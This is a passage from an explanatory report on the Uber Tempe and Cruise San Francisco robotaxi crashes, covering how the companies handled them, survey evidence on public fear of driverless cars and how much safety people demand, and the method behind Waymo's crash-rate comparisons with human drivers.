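For the next second the car did not brake for her, because Uber had designed the software to wait one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The software did not warn the operator when the wait began. After the wait, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether, and never just to make a collision less severe. Even within Uber's limit on braking, a car could lose about 16 miles per hour every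 second once the brakes were fully on, so braking too late to prevent a collision could still save a pedestrian's life. With 0.2 seconds left before impact, the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently.

The Volvo came from the factory with emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber had it switch off whenever the automated driving system was on, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. The factory system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but a British test centre got a similar result with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radar and worked out with Volvo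 which commands should take priority, which it could presumably have done before.

### The operator and her employer

That left the safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, whose phone was streaming a television show during the whole trip. She looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. This time, she looked up about one second before the impact. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, which the NTSB thought was probably enough to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her more slowly.

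The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. A researcher recording one critical reason per crash, as in the survey behind the 94% figure, would have stopped there. The NTSB also examined why she was inattentive, and much of its explanation concerned Uber.

People are very bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse at it as the machine becomes more reliable. Psychologists call this *automation complacency*. Vasquez had already completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to make notes. It then gave the driver a tablet for the notes and removed the second person, which let it run more cars. Other companies, including Cruise, kept two people in each car, according to Fortune (2019).

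Uber had cameras pointing at its operators, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. When they did, they caught 18 operators using their phones in less than a year. They fired nine and retrained the rest. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked Vasquez's recordings, and she had received a reward for good performance a few months earlier. The unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department or full-time safety manager.

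Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers. They practised on a closed course with motorised dummies, and several told investigators that they met real jaywalkers all the time. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, yet nobody had made sure that the software allowed for jaywalkers.

The list of contributing factors also includes Herzberg's own conduct. She crossed in front of an approaching car, near signs that forbade crossing, with a high level of methamphetamine in her blood. The strip between the carriageways had a brick path that looked like a footpath, which the city has since replaced with rocks. The state of Arizona is also on the list, because it did not require companies to apply before testing a car with an operator inside, or to explain how they would keep that operator attentive to the road.

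### How Uber's programme ended

Uber stopped testing in every city the day after the crash. A week later Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests, but no other company's. Toyota paused its own tests, while Waymo kept driving in the Phoenix suburbs and opened a paid service there in December 2018. That same month Uber returned to public roads on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car and a top speed of 25 miles per hour. By then it had a safety department, and its software no longer discarded an object's past movements or waited a second before braking. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash with the newer software, the car began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact and stopped before reaching Herzberg.

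In March 2019 a county attorney found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years' probation. No court has punished anyone else for the crash, although the investigators traced it to decisions made well above her.

Uber sold the unit in December 2020 to Aurora, a start-up working on driverless lorries and cars, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. It's hard to say how much the crash contributed to the sale. Because of the crash, the programme had spent nine months off the road and lost most of its test routes. But Uber had also promised investors a profit, the pandemic had reduced demand for its ordinary rides, and the unit was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year with nothing to sell.

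### San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022. By the autumn of 2023 its cars had covered more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian, but they had annoyed many residents by stopping in the middle of streets and getting in the way of fire engines. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, asked the company to halve its fleet.

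On the evening of October 2 a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing against the light, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and drove off. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her, then stopped. A human driver might have done no better up to this point.

The software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over out of traffic, and failed to detect the woman under the car. The robotaxi dragged her forward about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. It could have gone as far as 100 feet. According to the programmer Dan Luu's published notes on the case, it stopped early only because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg, and the software classified the difference in wheel speeds as a broken sensor. She survived with severe injuries.

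### What Cruise told the authorities

GM and Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate how Cruise had dealt with officials after the crash. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, and Cruise (2024) filed their unusually detailed report with a state regulator.

The first news stories blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. Cruise's executives had a short video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman first, and spent the night trying to correct the story. At 3:45 in the morning, an employee told colleagues that the robotaxi had driven on after the collision, apparently with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees had heard about it by the time the company began to brief officials. Senior managers discussed whether to correct their press statement and decided not to. Well into the afternoon, their staff were still telling reporters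 that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact.

That day Cruise also briefed the mayor's office, the DMV and NHTSA. Each time, it planned to play a 45-second video that included the dragging, let it "speak for itself" and answer questions. Nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. The employee who played the video was at home with a bad internet connection, and the picture froze or went blank. DMV officials later said they had never seen the end of it. A search of the employee's computer did not establish which version he had shown.

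In the last meeting of the day, with the city's police, fire and transport departments, the video played properly. The officials immediately noticed that the car had moved with the woman under it, and asked about it. So the plan could work when people could see the video. This makes the silence in the earlier meetings look worse, because Cruise's staff knew the connection had failed. After the DMV meeting, one employee reportedly told a colleague that they were lucky nobody had asked.

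Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours, but its first two written reports, which a paralegal prepared, left out the dragging. NHTSA's rules require a company to describe what happened after a crash as well as before it. The public learned of the dragging on October 6, when Forbes quoted a local politician.

Cruise's other cars all had the same software, and on October 3 its engineers asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and his deputy decided against it, and Vogt called the crash an extremely rare "edge case". The cars kept carrying passengers for three more weeks.

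### The suspension and GM's exit

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars were not safe around an injured pedestrian and that Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, also suspended Cruise's permit, according to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024). Cruise then stopped its driverless cars in every other city and recalled all 950 to install new software that would have kept the car still.

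Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise's staff did not set out to deceive regulators. The lawyers blamed bad leadership, poor coordination and an "us versus them" attitude, and called the suspension a self-inflicted wound. There are reasons to be careful with both conclusions. GM and Cruise paid for the work, and the lawyers did not interview any regulators. They were not asked to examine whether the cars were safe, so they could not assess the DMV's other reason for the suspension. Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had been completely open, though probably for a shorter time.

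Luu makes a different objection, that the conduct the report condemns is normal in technology companies and that most of them would probably have been less open. That may well be right, but most technology companies don't run two-tonne cars among pedestrians, and the regulators who license those cars depend on what the company tells them.

By January 2024 the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating too, Smart Cities Dive reported. Federal prosecutors took a harsher view than Quinn Emanuel. In November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. The utilities commission settled for $112,500, after Cruise first offered $75,000. The three penalties total about $2.1 million, a tiny fraction of the more than $10 billion that GM had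 spent on Cruise since 2016.

Losing time and staff did Cruise far more damage. Vogt resigned in November 2023, and the next month Cruise cut about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it put some cars back on the road with human drivers, but it never again carried passengers without a driver. On December 10, 2024, GM announced that it would stop paying for robotaxis and move Cruise's engineers to driver assistance. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to build the business.

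The competition was mainly Waymo, whose paid rides grew from about 10,000 a week in the spring of 2023 to more than 150,000 by the autumn of 2024. Cruise might have lost to Waymo anyway, but the suspension gave Waymo more than a year to pull ahead, so GM's commercial explanation is hard to separate from the crash.

### Why only one company stopped

Uber made its worst mistakes before its crash, and Cruise made its worst afterwards. In Tempe, the software failed as engineers expect unfinished systems to, and the woman died because Uber had removed or neglected nearly all the safeguards meant to catch such a failure. In San Francisco, the software's mistake injured the woman further, but what Cruise said and left out about the crash gave regulators a reason to doubt everything else it told them. People at both companies had the information they needed in time to act on it.

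Both companies also corrected their software fairly quickly, but their programmes still ended. The Boeing 737 MAX returned to service after its crashes, and the difference was probably the customers. Airlines needed the MAX back, whereas Uber's unit had no paying passengers at the time, and Cruise's passengers could call a Waymo or a car with a driver.

The two companies' rivals hardly suffered. Waymo's business grew quickly after October 2023, and in March 2024 the same utilities commission that had suspended Cruise allowed Waymo to expand to Los Angeles. Kasperson and colleagues' example of Swiss cheese, where bacteria in one maker's product cut sales for all makers, would have suggested that Waymo would lose passengers. Cruise's own misconduct seems to have made it easier to spare Waymo, since officials could punish Cruise for concealment without deciding anything about driverless cars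 in general. They could not do this if every company shared the same fault.

Two cases cannot prove much, and driverless-car companies can also fail without an accident. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint company, Argo AI, in October 2022, after spending billions of dollars on it. Argo had had no crash like Uber's or Cruise's, but its owners decided that a profitable business was too far off. Some of the companies that have an accident would therefore have failed anyway.

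The pattern may not hold in future either. In 2018 and 2023, a strong competitor was there to carry on. Waymo now provides most of America's robotaxi rides, and California has since restricted the company over its repeated failures.

### Fear before and after

AAA, the American motoring organisation, has asked drivers since 2016 whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. The share who were afraid rose from 63% in December 2017 to 73% in April 2018, and *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) describes the Tempe crash as one of several incidents that had eroded people's trust.

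| AAA survey | Drivers afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 75% |
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018, after Tempe | 73% |
| Early 2019 | 71% |
| Early 2021 | 54% |
| Early 2022 | 55% |
| Early 2023 | 68% |
| Early 2024, after the Cruise crash | 66% |
| Early 2025 | 61% |

AAA questions roughly 1,000 people each time, so chance alone can produce a difference of about four points between two surveys. The ten-point rise after Tempe was therefore almost certainly real, but the surveys don't show that Herzberg's death caused it. Other events between the two surveys could also have affected the answers. Five days after she died, a Tesla running Autopilot crashed in California and killed its driver, and many people would not have distinguished driver assistance from a driverless car.

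The rest of the series gives more reason for caution. Fear fell by 15 points during 2017, and nobody has tied that fall to any single event. It rose by 13 points between early 2022 and early 2023, months before the Cruise crash. After that crash, which received enormous coverage and ended in a suspension, fear fell by two points, which is within the margin of error. Fear was already high by then, so it had less room to rise, but this is still not what one would expect if each notorious crash frightened more people.

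When 71% were still afraid in 2019, Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive engineering, said the cause might be the attention given to incidents or simply fear of the unknown (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2019). Experiments can separate such causes better than polls, because researchers can show different people the same crash and change only who was driving.

The increase after Tempe lasted at least nine months but had disappeared by 2021. Whatever caused it, it did not stop Waymo from opening its service in Arizona. Waymo's rides also multiplied despite the high level of fear in 2024. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that only 9% of drivers said that year that they would trust a self-driving car, and 13% the year after. A robotaxi company needs only a small share of a city's people as customers, as long as the rest tolerate its cars. AAA's question does not measure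 that tolerance, because it asks people about riding in a self-driving car.

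## 2018 to 2026: How much safer people want the machine to be

In surveys, most people want a driverless car to be several times safer than a human driver before they accept it. RAND's modelling supported letting the cars onto the road once they were 10% safer, but only about one American in nine has agreed to ride in one that safe. Most Americans also think a driverless car is more dangerous than one driven by an average person, which the companies dispute.

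### Four to five times as safe

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people in China for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, and Liu, Wang and Vincent used the same method with 549 people in South Korea for *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*. Interviewers approached people in places such as parks, shopping malls and bus stations and randomly gave each person questions about either human-driven or self-driving cars, so nobody was asked to compare the two. People rated a range of risks of death, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". One typical risk was one road death a year for every 10,000 people.

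The share who chose one of the last two answers fell as the risk rose, by roughly the same number of percentage points for each tenfold increase. The researchers could therefore work backwards from a share of people, such as half, to the risk that this share would accept:

| Road deaths a year per million people | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Half would accept from human-driven cars | 10 | 2.1 |
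| Half would accept from self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Ratio | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Actual road deaths | 85 | 188 |

Averaged over acceptance levels from 30% to 80%, the ratio was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China. For injuries it was 4.0 and 2.4, and for property damage it was 3.5 in both countries. A car four times as safe as a human driver causes 75% fewer deaths, and one five times as safe causes 80% fewer.

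The absolute levels are hard to take literally. Half of the Korean respondents would accept only about an eighth of the risk they already face from road traffic, and half of the Chinese respondents only about a ninetieth, yet people in both countries travel by road every day. The ratio is more believable, because both groups answered on the same scale and presumably asked for too much safety in the same way. Liu and colleagues still used the absolute levels to suggest that driverless cars should ideally be dozens to hundreds of times safer than today's traffic. No human driver could meet that standard, and they did not mean for regulators to apply it immediately.

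To find out why people are stricter with the machine, the researchers asked students to imagine a taxi ride. Some read about a human driver and others about a self-driving taxi, and both groups learned that it was exactly as safe as the average human driver. A further group of 120 Korean students read about a self-driving taxi five times as safe. The Korean averages, on scales from 1 to 10, were:

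| | Human driver | Self-driving, equally safe | Self-driving, five times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear and dread | 3.5 | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| Trust | 6.2 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| Acceptance of the risk | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Willingness to ride | 6.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 |

Students accepted the risk of the self-driving taxi as readily as that of the human driver when the taxi was five times as safe, but they still feared it more, much as Gregory and Mendelsohn's results on dread would suggest.

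In both China and South Korea, lower trust accounted statistically for the lower acceptance of risk, and fear did not. Fear mattered more for whether people were willing to ride. This suggests that trust affects how much risk people accept, but Liu and colleagues measured trust without varying it, so they could not show that more trust would produce more acceptance. They also did not test a taxi that was two or three times as safe. The Korean result is consistent with people demanding five times the safety, but a smaller margin might have been enough.

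### Drivers who think they are better than average

People who drive will compare a driverless car with their own driving. Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023), in *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, asked 1,203 Americans how safely they drove compared with others in their state. Among those who answered by percentile, more than 90% put themselves in the safer half of drivers, though only 50% of drivers can be in that half.

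Some of this confidence may be justified when the comparison is with the average crash rate, because a few terrible drivers raise the average. If nine drivers have one crash each and the tenth has 11, the average is two and nine of the ten are better than average, although nine out of ten drivers cannot be in the safer half.

*Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?* (Nees, 2019) found that most American drivers wanted a self-driving car to be safer than they believed they were themselves. They wanted this before riding in one, buying one or allowing such cars on public roads.

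Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, measured the effect in a sample of 1,745 Americans from the polling company YouGov. They asked what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like the respondent, and the median answer was 66%. They also asked how safe a ride-hailing car would have to be before the respondent would use it. Half the sample answered about a self-driving car and half about a human driver with a known safety record. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

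Suppose the average driver has 10 crashes per million miles (an invented figure). An average driver who believes, like the median respondent, that they have 66% fewer crashes than average thinks their own rate is 3.4.

| The car's advantage over the average driver | Its crashes per million miles | What the driver thinks switching would do | What it would really do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% safer | 9 | Multiply their risk by 2.6 | Cut it by 10% |
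| 50% safer | 5 | Multiply it by 1.5 | Cut it by 50% |
| 68% safer | 3.2 | Cut it by 6% | Cut it by 68% |
| 90% safer | 1 | Cut it by 71% | Cut it by 90% |

A car that would halve this driver's risk seems to them to raise it by 50%. The 68% in the table is the reduction in crashes that IIHS, the insurers' institute, measured for Waymo's cars in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). That makes the cars about three times as safe as human drivers, only slightly safer than the median driver believes themselves to be. Waymo's own figure of 82% fewer injury crashes makes them between five and six times as safe by that measure. Waymo may therefore already meet the Korean and Chinese demand for four to five times the safety for injuries, but that demand was about deaths, which are much harder to measure.

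Bonnefon takes the reasoning further in The MIT Press Reader's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?*, arguing that if only 2% of drivers think they are below average, only 2% will be interested in a car that drives slightly better than average. That conclusion is too strong, because people also choose a ride for its price or convenience. In his own survey with Shariff and Rahwan, 11% of respondents would have taken the car that was 10% safer.

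There is also reason to doubt that people demand such safe driverless cars mainly because they overrate their own driving. Shariff and colleagues suspected that many people had misread the awkwardly worded question about accidents, so they asked another 896 Americans to rank themselves by percentile instead. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers. People who rated themselves highly again wanted the car to be safer, but the same correlation would appear if some respondents tended to choose high values on any sliding scale.

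A third study, with 1,925 online workers, tested the cause directly. Half of them first read that most people overrate themselves, with driving as one of the examples. Their opinion of their own driving fell by about 12 percentile points, and they became less demanding of human drivers. Their demands on self-driving cars did not change detectably. Across the whole study, people wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers on average, and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%. (These are ranks, so 79% here does not mean 79% fewer crashes.)

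At the other extreme, 19 people in the second study would have ridden in a self-driving car that ranked among the very worst drivers, while only one would have ridden with a human driver that bad. Such enthusiasts are too few to win an election, but a robotaxi company can find enough early customers among them.

### What people believe about the cars

YouGov polled 1,112 American citizens in May for *Driverless Cars* (2026). Asked which was currently safer to ride in, 65% chose a car driven by an average person and 7% chose a driverless car. When YouGov replaced the average person with "you", the figures rose only to 72% and 8%.

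That change of wording should have made a much bigger difference if drivers rejected the machine mainly because they overrate themselves. The same people answered both questions and may have wanted to be consistent, but the result agrees with the failure of Shariff's correction. Most respondents seem to think the machine drives worse than other people do, not just worse than they do themselves.

This belief conflicts with Waymo's record, but it isn't simply wrong, because YouGov asked about "a driverless car" and some people may have pictured a Tesla on driver assistance or a company without a good safety record. When YouGov asked what would happen to deaths and injuries if driverless cars became widespread, 34% expected more, 21% expected fewer, and 29% did not know.

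Better evidence has not obviously changed many minds. In an October 2025 Gallup poll, 13% of Americans thought driverless cars were the safest option, down from 18% in 2018, according to the Miami Herald. But in another Gallup series, reported in *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who thought AI drives worse than people had fallen by seven points since 2023, mostly because more people now thought it drives about equally well. The direction of the trend depends on whether pollsters ask which driver is safest or whether the machine is worse.

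Supporters of driverless cars often point out how badly people drive. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, found in a 2024 Pew survey that Americans who worried more about local speeding, drink-driving and phone use were slightly more inclined to favour AI as a driver. But they were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, which lowered their opinion of it as a driver, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, found in the same survey that opinions of AI as a driver depended on how much people trusted AI, not on how much it worried them. A survey taken at one time cannot show what would change people's minds, but this result agrees with the Korean and Chinese experiments on the importance of trust.

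### Who gets the blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues described hypothetical crashes in which a person and a machine shared the driving, and asked participants whom they blamed. When only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both had made mistakes, they blamed the person more than the machine.

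Liu and colleagues report another experiment from that period, in which people judged crashes involving self-driving cars to be more severe and less acceptable than equivalent crashes involving ordinary cars.

Both findings can be true, because Awad's participants were dividing blame between the human and the car, while the other participants were judging how bad the crash was. Someone can hold the human responsible and still think the car should not have been on the road. Courts have also assigned responsibility differently, punishing only the safety operator in the Uber case but making the company pay damages in the Tesla case.

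Robotaxi companies can take little reassurance from Awad's result, because their cars have no driver to blame. If the car makes the only mistake, the company is the obvious one to blame. If another driver is partly at fault, people may divide the blame, but only if they hear about that driver. After the Cruise crash, people did not hear about the other driver at first.

Barkenbus's warning about promises of safety has some experimental support. Shariff and colleagues cite research by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff on *betrayal aversion*, the tendency to react especially badly when something meant to protect people hurts them. In one experiment, people awarded higher punitive damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. In another, people willingly chose a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working over one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01%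 chance of causing harm, even though the second was less likely to fail them overall.

A robotaxi is mainly a means of transport, but a company that advertises it as a way to end road deaths invites people to judge it as a safety device, like the smoke alarm. Shariff and colleagues therefore suggest that companies talk less about safety and more about convenience. When YouGov asked Americans about the advantages of a driverless taxi, 45% chose not having to tip, 40% chose availability at all hours, and only 17% chose fewer accidents. But if companies stop discussing their safety record, people who wrongly think the cars are worse than an average driver are less likely to learn otherwise.

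### Reluctance in other countries

Unease about driverless cars is common well beyond the United States. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) combined surveys of about 42,000 adults in 29 countries and found that 57% were uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. Some of the interviews date from 2022, and the American ones from 2024, so many respondents were judging cars that hardly existed near them.

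People in Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable than most. South Koreans also wanted self-driving cars to cause less than a fifth of the deaths, so a country can combine a strict standard with a fairly relaxed attitude. Differences between countries explained only about 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes, and the rest was between people in the same country.

Britons were the most wary in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, with 73% uneasy. They were also a little more hostile than Americans when YouGov asked both about driverless taxis. In Britain, 79% had little or no trust in the taxis, compared with 74% in America, and 85% would choose a human driver at the same price and convenience, compared with 78% in America.

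The public does not seem to object to automation itself. Most Londoners would be comfortable on self-driving trains, especially with a member of staff on board, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology*. Trains on London's Docklands Light Railway have run without a driver in a cab since 1987, so the idea is familiar. Trains also run on their own tracks, where cyclists' movements are rarely a concern. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* reports that most Londoners are uncomfortable with self-driving cars but tend to believe that the cars will one day be as safe as human-driven ones.

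### Why riders are more comfortable

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. It found that 5% had ridden in a driverless car and that 71% would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in one (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Among those who had ridden in one, 40% would be very or extremely comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of those who had not.

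People who are already comfortable with driverless cars are more likely to choose to ride in one, which statisticians call *self-selection*. This makes it hard to tell how much a ride itself reduces fear. It may help, because an uneventful trip makes the technology less unfamiliar, and unfamiliarity is one of Slovic's two factors. Shariff and colleagues also mention many anecdotes of nervous passengers who relaxed soon after getting in.

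Self-selection could produce Pew's figures on its own. They imply that about 7 adults in 100 were very or extremely comfortable, and that two of those seven had ridden. Of the other 93, about three had. Suppose riding had changed nobody's mind. The figures would be the same if comfortable people were simply nine times as likely as everyone else to try it:

(2 ÷ 7) ÷ (3 ÷ 93) ≈ 9.

That is quite plausible for a new, optional service that runs in only some cities. The truth is probably a mixture, and researchers could separate the two by giving free rides to randomly chosen people and surveying them before and after.

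Comparing people by region is slightly better, because hardly anyone chooses where to live based on robotaxis. In YouGov's May poll, 22% of people in the West, where Waymo has operated longest, were very worried about driverless cars, compared with 44% in the Northeast. The poll included only about 250 people in the West and 200 in the Northeast, and the regions differ in many other ways. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that seeing the cars every day may calm people, or at least does not alarm them.

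Pollsters disagree on how many Americans have ridden in a driverless car. *America Meets the Self-Driving Car* (Batur and Pendyala) estimates about 7%, from a University of Texas survey of 8,567 adults in February and March 2026. YouGov found 4% and Gallup about 10%. Wording may explain part of the difference. Pew asked "Do you ever ride in a driverless car" (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, Pew Research Center, 2026), and someone who had tried it once on holiday might reasonably answer no. Other respondents may have counted a trip in a friend's Tesla.

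### Refusing a ride and wanting a ban

Someone can refuse to ride in a driverless car and still be content for others to do so, as many people feel about motorcycles. Unlike AAA, YouGov asked about both attitudes:

| | Britain, January 2026 | United States, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling to ride | 68% | 55% |
| Against allowing them | 62%, on British roads | 51%, as taxis in their own town |
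| In favour of allowing them | 20% | 31% |

The British figures come from YouGov's poll of 5,168 adults, which also asked about willingness to ride. In both countries, the share who would keep the cars off the road is almost as large as the share who would not get in. Some people may refuse to ride but still accept the cars on the road, but the small gap between the two shares suggests that this gives the companies limited protection.

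Pedestrians' fears may help explain this. In May, 61% of Americans would have felt unsafe as a passenger in a driverless car and 62% as a pedestrian in a city with driverless cars. When J.D. Power, a consumer research company, asked about particular errands, 54% of consumers had high trust in self-driving vehicles for collecting food, but only 31% did for transporting children. A car endangers pedestrians just as much on either errand, so people answering that question were evidently thinking about who was inside.

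Opposing driverless cars in a poll is also much weaker than campaigning to ban them. In the American poll, 30% strongly opposed driverless taxis in their town and 21% opposed them somewhat, but most respondents did not think their town had any. On regulation of driverless cars, 71% wanted more and 6% wanted less. Stricter rules would not necessarily keep a careful company off the road, and could help it if they made its safety record easier to believe. Votes in cities and states are a better test than polls of what people will insist on.

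YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that during 2026, Americans' general impression of Waymo got worse while more of them considered using it. The two changes may have happened among different people. As the service reaches more cities, more residents have a reason to consider a ride, while people elsewhere know the company mainly from the news. Waymo could therefore gain passengers and lose political support in the same year.

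### Jobs and corporate power

Safety is only one of people's concerns about driverless cars. When YouGov asked Americans in May about the disadvantages of driverless taxis, 59% chose technical malfunctions and the same share chose job losses for human drivers. More people expected driverless cars to have a negative effect on the job market (43%) than on road safety (32%). In Britain, job losses are people's biggest fear about driverless cars, according to *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026).

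This worry extends to AI in general. Across the 29 countries that Bautista and colleagues studied, about 60% of adults worried that AI and other machines would take over many human jobs within ten years. In the United States, about 68% did.

Taxi drivers have more reason to oppose robotaxis as the cars become safer, because safer cars are stronger competitors. Companies that treat all opposition as a misunderstanding about safety will misjudge these drivers, and so will pollsters who ask only about comfort.

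Objections to corporate power are harder to measure. The closest figures are Gallup's on AI in business. In 2026, 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier, and 79% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 73%. In the same survey, opinions of AI as a driver had improved since 2023. Some Americans may be coming to accept that AI can drive while trusting the companies that own it less.

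## 2020 to 2026: Driverless crash rates measured against human drivers

On the streets where Waymo operates, its driverless cars have about a fifth as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers, and about a twentieth as many crashes that kill or seriously injure someone. Waymo calculates these figures itself, but it uses crash reports that a federal agency requires and publishes, so outsiders can check most of the work. Outsiders can't calculate crash rates for other American robotaxi companies, because those companies don't publish their mileage.

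### What it means to be involved in a crash

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies with automated driving systems to report their crashes, under what it calls a standing general order. Waymo takes its crashes from these reports and divides them by its *rider-only miles*, the miles its cars drive with no human driver or safety operator inside. (The name is slightly misleading, because the miles include trips with no rider either, such as a drive to the charging depot.)

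These reports cover far more collisions than police statistics do. Until June 2025 a company had to report contact that caused any damage, so scraping a car's underside on the way into a car park counted as a crash. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour, and few people would call the police about a collision that minor.

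NHTSA has since relaxed the order. Companies now generally have to report a crash without injuries only if it causes more than $1,000 of damage, but they must still report a smaller one if no other vehicle was involved or if their own car hit another vehicle. Waymo (2025) pointed out in its release notes that no statistics on human drivers follow this rule, so it stopped comparing minor crashes. Its main comparisons now cover crashes with any reported injury, an inflated airbag, or a death or serious injury.

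Waymo counts every such crash in which one of its cars was in traffic and something or someone touched it, whoever was at fault. On the night of August 7, 2026, an SUV in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo, and he died, as Ardary (2026) reported in *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*. The Waymo was in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). By Waymo's rule this is a fatal crash involving a Waymo, although a human driver hit the man first. (It is not in the latest figures, which end in June and do not cover Dallas.)

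Waymo's figures include crashes that weren't its fault, but so do the figures for human drivers. Removing those crashes from only one side would make the comparison unfair.

The same rule leaves out some crashes that a Waymo helped to cause. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not yet qualified for freeways onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane. Two minutes later, an SUV trying to drive around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). Two people in the truck complained of back pain. The comparison leaves out this crash because no vehicle touched the Waymo, and police data leave out untouched vehicles too. Only two of the 78 crashes with injuries or airbag deployments that Understanding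 AI examined were of this kind, so including them would hardly change the rate.

### How many crashes human drivers would have had

For the human benchmark, Waymo uses police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, without the freeways. It then adjusts for where in each county its cars actually drive, because people crash more often in dense districts. Suppose people have two injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and six downtown, and a quarter of Waymo's miles are in the suburbs (invented numbers). The benchmark would be

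(0.25 × 2) + (0.75 × 6) = 5 injury crashes per million miles.

The comparison also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. Over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, that is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A driverless fleet's crash rate counts every crash involving one of its own cars, so it should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers look nearly 80% more dangerous than them.

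Finally, people do not report all their crashes. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the injury benchmark to

reported rate ÷ (1 − 0.32) = 1.47 × reported rate.

It makes no such correction for crashes that deployed an airbag or caused a serious injury, because nobody has a good estimate of how many go unreported. The lack of a correction probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are. Waymo requests the police report on each crash it has reported as serious or fatal, and counts it as a serious-injury crash if the officer recorded a death or an incapacitating injury. The human figures use the same police categories.

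In a peer-reviewed study in the journal Traffic Injury Prevention, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million rider-only miles with human benchmarks for each type of crash. Waymo's latest figures apply the same methods to almost five times the distance.

### The record through June 2026

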